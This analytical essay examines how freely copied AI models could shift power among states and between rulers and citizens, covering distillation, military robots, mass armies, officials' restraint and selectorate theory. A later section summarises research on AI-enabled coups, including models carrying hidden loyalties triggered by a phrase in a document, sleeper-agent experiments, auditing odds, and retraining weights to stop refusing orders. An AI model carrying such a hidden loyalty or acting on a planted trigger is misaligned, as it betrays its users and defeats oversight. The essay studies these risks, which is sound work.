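Public releases do not yet show the leaders' advantage growing. K3.1 Pro was fewer days behind the frontier at its release than K3 had been a few months earlier. But a lag measured in days does not account for changes in the pace of progress. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast by the autumn of 2026, the 64 days between the release of its Claude Fable 5.1 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights covered as much progress as 128 days would have before.

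### Catching up by distillation

Distillation is one reason followers may be able to keep up with a faster leader. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Because the stronger model has already found solutions, the weaker one can learn from them instead of searching for its own. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $25,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

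Mozilla's figures are consistent with open-weight models catching up to closed ones. The time horizon of open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. Distillation alone is unlikely to close it completely, because a developer that learns from another company's model has less to learn as the gap narrows. Mozilla's data also don't show how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from the developers' own discoveries, which may account for much of it.

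Distillation also works only on a model that the follower can query, so it can shorten L, the lag behind public models, but not P, the time that a leader keeps a model to itself. Closed developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's full reasoning and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. They can also hold a model back, but then they lose the income from selling access. Competition for customers pushes leaders to release models early, which gives followers something to learn from. A leader that gained more from its own research than from sales would have less reason to release anything.

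Smaller users can also use distillation to make models for a single job. An army, for example, can download a large open-weight model and use it to train a small one that recognizes vehicles from a drone and can run on a cheap chip.

### When an older model is good enough

Many tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, it cannot get much further ahead, while the access effect continues to bring others up to it. Sorting supply requests probably has such a ceiling. In Mozilla's comparison, either the open or the closed model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

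For such tasks, a group that needs a fixed level of ability gets it L months after the leader does and then has it permanently. Fast progress helps this group because open-weight models reach more of the levels it cares about each year. A small state can therefore gain abilities it never had before, even as fast progress leaves it further behind a great power in a contest.

Extra inference can shorten the wait. In the Lyptus study, raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is more than a threefold gain, while the measured open-weight lag corresponded to a twofold difference in time horizon. If an open-weight model gained as much from extra tokens, its user could reach the leader's level immediately by spending about five times as much per task. The leader can also spend more, so this helps with tasks of fixed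 difficulty but not in contests against the leader.

Pilz and colleagues expect the opposite result where people compete directly. In automated trading, a tiny speed advantage can win most of the profit. Electronic warfare may be similar, because a slight difference in speed decides whether a radio can change frequency before the enemy jams it. Such fields favour whoever has the newest model, even if a copied model is almost as good.

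### Armies that adopt slowly

The newest model gives an army no advantage until its soldiers use it. The army first has to approve the model, connect it to its systems, test it and train people, which adds to the lag. The table gives three invented cases. The total lag is the time since the best closed model first reached the level of the model in use.

| Force | Lag when it gets the model | Time to adopt | Total lag |
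|---|---|---|---|
| Large army, slow adoption, closed model | 0 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Small army, open-weight model | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Large army, fast adoption, closed model | 0 months | 3 months | 3 months |

If capability doubles every six months, the small army's model is four times as capable as the slow army's, even though the small army started with an older model. The fast army's model is 2.8 times as capable as the small army's. An army that replaces its model only every two years adds another year to its average lag.

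Large armies don't have to be slow. The companies behind Maven, for example, improved it in 90-day cycles. But the Pentagon also found it hard to replace Claude in classified systems, and bigger forces usually have more old equipment to connect and more offices that must agree. This is the organizational hurdle in Horowitz's theory, and it matters more when progress is rapid. An army that took two years to adopt a weapon lost little if the weapon stayed useful for thirty, but the same delay with AI can leave it four doublings behind.

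AI companies have almost no such delay, since their own staff can use a model as soon as it is trained. A company that has a model three months before release is 27 months ahead of the slow army in the table, which is a more than twentyfold advantage at the same doubling time. The company has no tanks or soldiers, so this lead would matter mainly in research, software and hacking. A government can gain some of the lead by bringing the company's engineers into its forces, but the government will then depend more on the company.

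## What follows if machines replace soldiers

A rifle needs someone to carry and fire it, so a ruler who relies on rifles depends on many people's willingness to serve, and those people can ask for something in return. A ruler who replaced them with robots would no longer have to bargain for their service. A freely copied model that controls such robots could therefore spread military power among states while leaving ordinary people with less power over their own governments.

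### Mass armies and political rights

The idea that military service wins political rights goes back at least to *The Constitution of the Athenians*, an anonymous Greek text from about the fifth century BC. Athens's power at sea depended on oared warships, and most of the rowers came from the middle and lower classes, so the city had good reason to let men of those classes vote.

The modern version of the argument is about conscripts. A government that needs millions of soldiers can hardly afford to pay them all a market wage, so it drafts them, which amounts to a tax on their time and perhaps their lives. People resist the draft less if everyone has to serve and they have a say in how the country is run. They can also demand that the rich contribute more money. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave almost all adult men the vote in 1918.

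*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the richest people's share of income. Many scholars also trace the welfare state to these wars. To find out what made such large armies possible, the three researchers collected figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, giving them 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war.

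| Century | Average size of a great power's forces at war | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies had grown for centuries, but the share of the population serving in them rose only in the last of those centuries. Onorato and colleagues tested three possible turning points, allowing for fixed differences between countries. After 1859, when France first used railways heavily in a war, armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population serving was about 2 percentage points higher. The French Revolution of 1789 made no significant difference across the great powers, although many scholars credit it with inventing the nation in arms. After 1970, around when cruise missiles became practical, the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859.

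Their proposed explanation is mainly about supplies. Before railways, an army lived mostly off the surrounding land and went hungry if it stayed too long, which is one reason Napoleon's armies moved so fast. Trains could feed millions of men. Later, precision weapons let governments destroy targets from far away with fewer soldiers. In a more direct test, countries with more railway track mobilized more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilized fewer. After the researchers controlled for track and missiles, the dates 1859 and 1970 no longer had a significant effect.

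The evidence is better for railways than for missiles. Onorato and colleagues cite a study which found that, with few exceptions, governments did not lay extra track when they expected a war. This makes it less likely that governments built railways because they wanted large armies. The researchers have no similar check for cruise missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

### Guns without democracy

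A common objection is that guns came long before most people could vote. Infantry with longbows, pikes and firearms could beat mounted knights by about 1500, yet most Europeans waited another four centuries for the vote. China had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained an empire for another thousand years. When peasant rebels there overthrew a dynasty, they founded the Ming and put a new emperor on the throne.

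The size of armies would partly explain why voting rights spread so long after guns did, if what mattered was how many people a ruler needed. Before the railways, a great power at war typically needed less than 2 percent of its people as soldiers, and in many countries a man with money could legally avoid service. Most people therefore had little to bargain with, however good the infantry's weapons were.

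Mass armies did not reliably produce democracy. Russia made conscription universal in 1874, and the tsars ruled without an elected parliament for another three decades. Onorato and colleagues note that mass mobilization need only go with equal political rights, not democracy, and those rights can be very limited. Democracy has also outlasted the mass army. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from those it no longer drafted.

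The rival economic explanation is that ordinary people could always threaten their rulers, but the industrial revolution made their work far more valuable. A factory owner or a finance minister lost much more from a strike or a revolt than a medieval lord did, and so had more reason to make concessions. Defenders of the military explanation reply that workers can be enslaved even when their work is valuable, as in a diamond mine, unless they can also threaten those in charge.

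Railways, factories and mass armies arrived together, so timing cannot show whether people won and kept their rights mainly because rulers needed them as soldiers or as workers. If rulers needed them mainly as soldiers, military robots alone would endanger those rights. If rulers needed them more as workers, robots in the army would matter much less than automation of the rest of the economy. Half a century of democracy without mass conscription favours the economic explanation, though all those governments still needed human soldiers and police to keep order.

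### When soldiers refuse to fire

Even a small army can decide whether a ruler survives a mass protest. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) cites an estimate that uprisings are 60 percent more likely to succeed when major parts of the security forces defect.

Grewal surveyed Algerian soldiers during the 2019 and 2020 protests, which drove President Abdelaziz Bouteflika from office. An in-person survey would have been too dangerous, so Grewal recruited people through Facebook advertisements and removed those who gave inconsistent answers or did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal. Of the 2,235 current and former military personnel who remained, 73.5 percent expected the military to refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 10.5 percent expected it to obey.

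As an experiment within the survey, Grewal reminded randomly chosen participants of the protesters' chant that the army and the people were brothers before asking them about repression. The reminder made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers about 8 points less likely. Senior officers responded more to the protesters' conduct. Those who saw the protests as entirely nonviolent were about 35 points more likely to expect restraint than those who saw some violence.

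The respondents were probably younger and richer than the army as a whole, and they predicted what "the military" would do, not what they would do themselves. Grewal chose this wording partly because soldiers base their own decisions on what they expect their comrades to do. The prediction was never fully tested, since the government did not send the regular army against the protesters.

A much broader study, *Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025), casts doubt on the idea that conscripts protect the public. It covered more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and found no evidence that conscription made soldiers less likely to use violence. Governments with conscript armies were also more likely to send soldiers against protesters. In Grewal's survey, too, being a conscript made no difference unless soldiers were reminded of the chant. Replacing conscripts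 with machines may therefore remove less protection than the mass-army argument suggests.

Soldiers can also refuse quietly, protecting protesters by arriving late or aiming high instead of openly disobeying. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) found in *Disaggregating Defection* that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk or withdraw their support from the regime, while desertion and changing sides were more common in violent conflicts. A robot would not arrive late or aim high unless its operator or software made it do so.

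Rulers already choose soldiers who are less likely to refuse orders. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, for example, used a mostly Sunni army in 2011 to put down largely Shia protesters, even though they stayed peaceful. Such a ruler needs a loyal group large enough to fill an army, but with robots a much smaller group might be enough.

### Occupation and the robot soldier

The 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* applies this history to AI. It begins with the familiar story that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy and gunpowder returned power to large numbers of ordinary men. Until recently, expensive modern weapons did not reverse this, because only governments with wide public support could raise enough money to compete with other great powers. The essay suggests that mass-produced smart weapons and better information may let a state make weapons whether or not its people support it,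 find and kill dissenters cheaply, and give robots orders that human soldiers would refuse.

The strongest reply in the comments is that an occupier can hold territory after a victory only if it persuades the people there to accept its government. Otherwise they hide rebels and stop working, and the occupier gets little from a modern economy. The commenter argues that only dense forces of riflemen and police have won this acceptance so far, and that robots are no better at persuading anyone. The same applies to a government facing its own people, because large protests can force it to occupy its own cities.

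Another commenter answers that the ruler may not want the people's work at all. Robots could guard mines and factories where other robots made goods and more robots. The first commenter replies that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population. The exception would be a ruler willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby.

The two sides therefore divide over whether a ruler needs the population's cooperation or only its land and resources. They also differ over how much the population could damage those resources if the ruler ignored it. A ruler who governs by force has to pay for enforcement and loses money from strikes and sabotage. If these costs are E, W and S, force is cheaper than making concessions at a cost of C when

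E + W + S < C.

The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars a year. Concessions cost 20 in every case.

| Situation | Enforcement | Lost work | Sabotage | Total cost of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers and workers | 30 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| Robot soldiers, human workers | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human soldiers, robot workers | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Robot soldiers and workers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
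| Robot soldiers and workers, heavy sabotage | 5 | 5 | 25 | 35 |

Robot soldiers alone do not make force worthwhile here, because the ruler still loses too much of the people's labor. Force becomes a better option for the ruler than concessions only when robots replace both soldiers and workers, and even then heavy sabotage can make concessions the better option again. The reply is therefore convincing for today's economies, which depend on millions of skilled people working. It is weaker for a country that gets its income from a few oil fields, and it would be weaker everywhere if machines did most of the work.

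A ruler willing to kill or expel the people would not face strikes or sabotage from them. Human soldiers have carried out such orders many times, but robots would remove the risk that the army might refuse.

Some wars do not require occupation. A third commenter points out that a country may only want to destroy its enemy's air defences and weapons factories, and to bomb them again whenever the enemy rebuilds. Robots and missiles are well suited to this. Such a campaign would let one state weaken another without governing it, so the need for local consent protects a people from foreign rule better than it protects their state's military power.

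### Military robots in late 2026

Ukraine has gone a long way towards replacing the soldiers who carry supplies to the front. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Most were simple supply runs. Small Russian drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for trucks, so the army sent vehicles without drivers. The robots also evacuate wounded soldiers, lay and clear mines, and attack Russian positions.

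EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports one battalion commander's estimate that ground robots handled about 80 percent of frontline logistics in Ukraine's Third Army Corps. The corps also claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres in an operation that relied heavily on drones. Commanders told Reuters that combining drones and ground robots could help make up for Ukraine's shortage of troops. An academic at King's College London called the result a local success rather than a decisive change in the war.

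Robots have done less well when they attack alone. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe thought the defeat would matter little, because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots and the next group might get through.

These machines still need many people. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots. Soldiers steer most of the vehicles by remote control, load them, and recover and repair the damaged ones. So far, the robots have mostly replaced drivers rather than riflemen. Scouts still search buildings on foot for Russian infiltrators, which is much closer to what an occupying army does than delivering ammunition is.

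General AI models are only beginning to control humanoid robots, which could in principle use a soldier's tools and enter a house. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and factory tasks with a simulated robot. The models practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only their notes and code from practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

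The results varied widely by task. Every model could walk the robot to its destination when the robot had nothing to carry, and GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart every time. But in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher, and none of them put any laundry in the washing machine. A soldier has to handle loose and awkward objects like these in mud or darkness, often under fire.

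Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that, on five sets of tests, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. The previous rise, from 17 to 25 percent, took a year. Robots are still slow, though, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace continued, the best system could do nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading test within a year, for about $12 each.

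### A free driver for an expensive vehicle

General language models now hold the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems built specifically for robots. If open-weight models catch up after their usual lag of several months, any army will be able to download much of the skill needed to control its machines.

Copying AI models changes the cost of training more than the cost of equipment. An army has to train every new driver, and it loses most of that skill when the driver dies. Once engineers have adapted a model to one vehicle, it can control a thousand, and the army keeps the model when it loses a vehicle. But the army still has to build or buy each replacement vehicle. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, a thousand ground robots cost $20 million.

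Robot losses can be large. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that destroying these robots had forced Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. Still, an army that runs out of robots needs people again, perhaps quickly, and a government that has stopped training soldiers or lost their goodwill would be in trouble.

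If an army's robots run a freely copied model, an enemy can download the same model and look for ways to defeat it, such as a painted pattern that makes a vehicle stop. A trick that works on one robot may work on the whole fleet. The army can reduce this risk by training its copy further and keeping the new version secret, but this takes engineers and test data that a small force may lack.

### Small populations and large ones

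Among states, robot soldiers would help those with money but few people. At the twentieth century's average rate of mobilization, a country of 5 million people could field 170,000 soldiers and a country of 100 million could field 3.4 million. But if the smaller country had an income of $80,000 per person and the larger one $4,000, both would have a total income of $400 billion and could afford equally large robot armies.

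Rich small states have built large armies before by hiring foreigners. In the figures of Onorato and colleagues, Sweden's forces in 1632 equalled 19 percent of its population, by far the highest share of the century, because so many of the soldiers were foreign. In several important battles late in the Thirty Years' War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. Half of the Dutch army was also foreign. Robots would let states build large armies even if they could not find enough mercenaries.

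Power among states would then depend more on revenue and less on population, as it did in the early modern battles that Gennaioli and Voth studied. This would disperse power where a small, rich country faces a populous, poor one, such as a Gulf monarchy beside a larger neighbour. It would not help a country that is small and poor, and it would extend the lead of one that is large and rich. A rival can also buy robots, as Russia has, so Ukraine's gain may last only until Russia has as many.

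Robots would probably help small states more in defence than in conquest. A country of 5 million could use them to guard its border, where it needs only to stop an invader. If it invaded a country of 100 million, it would need people to search houses, question witnesses and run local government, and it would soon run short of them.

### How many people can refuse

Between a state and its people, military robots mostly centralize power. They reduce the number of people whose obedience a government needs, and it can choose the remaining few for loyalty. Suppose a ruler needs N armed soldiers or robots to control the capital and has an army of A people. If each loyal person can keep k robots running, the ruler can succeed as long as the share of the army that refuses is no higher than

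1 − N/(k × A).

A ruler who has an army of 20,000 and needs 10,000 armed soldiers fails if more than half the army refuses. If robots replace those soldiers and one person can run ten robots, the ruler needs only 1,000 loyal people and can survive the refusal of 95 percent of the army. Mechanics and loaders must be loyal too, so if every ten robots need one operator and two people to maintain and load them, the ruler needs 3,000 loyal people and can survive the refusal of only 85 percent.

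The calculation assumes that the ruler knows who is loyal, has enough robots and can use them for police work. In late 2026 no government meets the last condition, because robots cannot yet reliably search a building or make an arrest. Each remaining operator may also have more leverage than a rifleman did. One commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that liberty came less from masses of replaceable infantry than from a large class of skilled soldiers whom rulers had to please, and that young engineers with drones could become such a class. They would have that leverage only while good operators were scarce, and a model that steers the drones itself makes operators easier to replace.

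Free copying increases the danger from a ruler in one respect, because it removes another group of people who could refuse to help. The company behind a closed model can refuse to let a government use it against its own people, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A ruler who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need a company's permission and can train the model to stop refusing orders.

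The same weights can also steer a rebel's drone. Small explosive drones are cheap enough for many groups to buy or assemble, so they resemble the rifles and grenades that Orwell called democratic weapons. Rebels with a weaker fleet than the government's can still make a mine or a power line very expensive to guard, which is the kind of heavy sabotage listed in the last row of the earlier table. But peaceful protesters gain almost nothing from these drones, and Grewal's results suggest that using them would make senior officers more willing to repress.

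A downloaded model can therefore replace a rifle better than it can replace a soldier's willingness to refuse orders. It may let a determined minority make a country hard to govern. But if robots replace soldiers, a peaceful majority loses its best chance of stopping a crackdown, which is that the people ordered to carry it out will refuse. A ruler who relies on robots also has a new reason to fear the few people who control their software, because those people could turn the whole force against him in a coup.

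## What follows if AI replaces officials

Earlier weapons could not collect taxes, process files or watch a population, so even a ruler with an obedient army needed officials for that work. Those officials could delay an order, leak it, bargain over it or refuse it. AI models can already do part of the officials' work.

### How officials restrain a ruler

Officials resisted Richard Nixon's White House several times. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the US tax service a list of Nixon's political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in his safe instead. Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, leaked details of the Watergate investigation to the Washington Post. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the White House. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The third in line obeyed,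 but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

A single refusal seldom stops an order, but it costs the ruler time and tells the public that something is wrong. Secrets are also harder to keep when more people have to know them. If m officials know of an illegal plan and each has an independent chance q of leaking it, the plan stays secret with a probability of

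(1 − q)ᵐ.

If each official has a 1 percent chance of leaking, a plan that needs 200 officials has a 13 percent chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 190 of them, the chance rises to 90 percent.

Officials mostly exercise discretion in routine work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover, points out that officials use their own judgement even when they apply rigid laws. Skilled officials can also bargain with a ruler, who may have nobody else who understands the tax system. The same discretion lets officials take bribes or obstruct the lawful policies of an elected government, so replacing them with AI could make a government more honest and efficient as well as more obedient.

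### The fewer supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory explains what a ruler has to give in return for support. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define the selectorate as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a dictatorship it may be the officers or party members with enough rank to install and remove leaders.

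Suppose that a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters and divides the money among them instead, each gets $100 and is happy to go without the public good. A hundred supporters would get only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. With R to spend and a public good worth v to each person, a coalition of W people prefers private rewards when

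R/W > v.

In the example, the turning point is 50 supporters. If AI let the leader rule with ten supporters instead of a hundred, the leader could stop providing the public good, and everyone outside the coalition would lose $20.

The remaining supporters may become more or less loyal, depending on whether AI shrinks the selectorate along with the coalition. A supporter who helps a challenger take power cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. In the model, the chance of getting one is W/S, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 100 and a selectorate of 10,000, the chance is 1 percent. If AI reduces the coalition to ten and the selectorate stays the same, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, and supporters will accept less to stay loyal. But if AI also reduces the selectorate to 20 people with the necessary rank or skill, the chance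 is 50 percent, and the ruler has to pay supporters well. A few engineers who run the whole administration could therefore be more demanding than thousands of clerks.

A leader in a working democracy needs votes to stay in power. Replacing clerks with AI therefore shrinks the coalition the leader depends on only if the leader can use the AI to rig an election or ignore the result. Human officials might have prevented either.

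The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) reran the main tests from a 2003 book by the theory's creators. Those tests were supposed to control for democracy, but the statistical method had the same effect as leaving it out. After Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book had attributed almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy to the largest coalitions, more than four times the corrected estimate.

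The theory's creators accepted the statistical criticism but maintained that coalition size matters. Two of them later developed a new measure of coalition size and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type in *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022). The countries with small coalitions have mostly been undemocratic in other ways too, so they cannot show what would happen if AI meant that an elected government no longer needed its officials.

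*Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* argues that good public services depend on a capable state and leaders who expect to stay in power, as well as a large winning coalition. AI could give a dictator a capable state and the expectation of staying in power while shrinking the coalition. Such a government could clean up the air or run good hospitals, but it would have less reason to do so.

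### What AI does in government offices

So far AI mostly helps officials instead of replacing them. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 percent of a working day, or the working time of some 1,200 people across the whole group. But a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no clear evidence of higher productivity. In 2025 the British government also tested Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations by theme. In more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation, it found nearly the same themes as officials did.

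Other governments have given AI more sensitive work. In 2025 an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, a job that would normally take many contract specialists. The news organization ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool read only the first few pages of each contract and badly misjudged the value of some. The engineer said that nobody should simply act on its output.

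Albania went furthest in nominally replacing an official with AI. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But the decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a person was still accountable for it.

Many public acts still need a human whom the law can hold responsible, because nobody can dismiss or imprison a model. A judge signs a sentence, and a minister answers to parliament. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects. A state also stays legally accountable for what its armed forces do, whoever supplied the software.

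A signature protects the public only if the person signing has a real chance to say no. An official who approves 960 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes officials who keep their signatures while machines determine which policies are feasible. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), automation may also erode staff expertise, which makes the change increasingly hard to reverse even when the system performs badly. After ten years, a tax office might have nobody left who could assess a difficult return by hand.

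### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. The argument is about AI that is much more capable than the systems of early 2025 and surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The paper identifies three dangers from such AI.

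One danger is an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential orders first, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, and AI takes over their work. Cheap AI labour would also let the president fully use legal powers that the state never had enough staff to exercise, for example by prosecuting opponents for minor offences it overlooks in everyone else. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the people who had helped.

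AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might replace its engineers with AI and order the AI to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build a successor with the same loyalty, and the company could eventually sell a compromised model to the army.

The third danger is exclusive access to the best model. If only a few executives or officials could use it, they would have better legal, political and technical advice than anyone trying to stop them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Someone who controlled the AI adviser that most officers relied on could have it tell them all at the same time that a coup had already succeeded.

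Open weights affect each danger differently.

| Danger | Effect of open weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal workforce | Spread it | Any government can train its copy to obey, without a supplier's consent |
| Hidden loyalty | Spread it, but make it easier to find | Every copy carries the loyalty, and outsiders can examine the weights |
| Exclusive access | Reduce it | Others get a similar model after the open-weight lag, though not similar computing power |

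Forethought's advice on exclusive access partly supports open weights. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, different groups could keep one another in check, and it recommends making AI for strategy and general office work public wherever possible. But it wants only government bodies to oversee AI for weapons design, and defenders to get hacking tools first. Developers cannot easily divide a model's abilities this way when they release its weights openly. For example, Moonshot tried to leave hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro but removed only a modest part of the skill.

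Open weights also don't protect against a model that a company has built and kept secret. A parliament with an older open-weight model might still be no match for an executive with the newest model and a large data centre.

### A hidden loyalty in every copy

If a developer plants a hidden loyalty in a model before releasing its weights, every copy will contain it. Nobody can recall those copies, so each user has to learn of the problem and switch models, and some never will.

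Someone who plants a hidden loyalty in a model might not be able to log in to a ministry's private copy, but the model could react to a phrase in a letter or tender document that the ministry asks it to read. Further training by the ministry might not remove the reaction. Forethought cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide their goals until they could act on them. In April 2025, Forethought thought that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very hard to plant a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. It expected both to change as AI took over AI research.

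Open weights let more people investigate a model. Suppose that 100 independent teams examine an open model and each has a 2 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one will find it. If three auditors with full access to a closed developer each had a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one would find it would be 49 percent. But the 87 percent falls quickly if the teams all use the same methods. Outside teams also usually lack the training data and code, which Forethought wants auditors to see because some traces may appear only there. If a long secret phrase triggers the loyalty, all 100 teams together may have almost no chance of guessing it.

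A user can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the original's to check that nobody altered the copy in transit, but this does not help if the developer planted a hidden loyalty in the original. Forethought also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised system cannot control the whole force. This protection fails if all the suppliers build on the same downloaded model, which they have an incentive to do because it costs nothing.

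### States that no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a broader argument that does not depend on a coup or secret plan. It assumes that states serve people largely because they need their taxes, work and military service. Governments adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rivals adopt it, and because, unlike officials, it does not build its own power base. Each step may improve public services, but together they give the state less reason to do what its people want.

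The paper compares this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. If repression reduces people's earnings by a fifth, a government that gets half its revenue from taxing those earnings loses 10 percent of its revenue, while one that gets a tenth loses only 2 percent. Paying everyone an income from the profits of AI would relieve poverty, but it would also make people depend on the state.

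The comparison has a well-known exception in Norway, which found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its parliament, courts and parties were already strong. Dependence on taxpayers may therefore matter more for winning rights than for keeping them. *Gradual Disempowerment* would answer that strong institutions also consist of people, and that AI, unlike oil, could take over much of the work inside them, such as drafting laws and advising judges.

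Free copying may slow the move towards a rentier state. Oil is easy to tax because a few fields produce large profits. If many companies can run the same free model, competition holds down their prices, and more of the gain goes to ordinary businesses and their customers. A government would still have to tax a broad economy, unless most of the profits went to the owners of chips.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states guide behaviour by threatening punishment, which an autonomous AI agent does not fear. An agent could break the law or spread sedition from abroad, and open weights make this more likely because the regime cannot control every copy of a model. Automation would also leave more citizens unemployed and angry. But the argument depends on AI acting in ways its owner cannot control.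 A regime that uses AI only for narrow jobs, such as sorting messages or checking tax returns, would face less danger from its own systems, though still some from other people's.

### When the supplier refuses

If AI replaces officials who could refuse orders, the company that supplies it may be able to refuse instead. In July 2025 the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for national security. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic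 Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish such a refusal. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon kept trying to work with the company, which did not fit well with a real fear of sabotage. On September 25 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge replied that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

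In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November, Morse thought the court probably would (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). If the ruling stands, other suppliers will know that they can lose government business by setting limits like Anthropic's.

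Even if the government does not punish a supplier for refusing, one supplier's refusal is a weak check, because the government can go to a competitor with looser terms. The refusal mainly delays the government and draws public attention, much as the resignations did in 1973. It would be a stronger check if all the leading suppliers kept the same limits.

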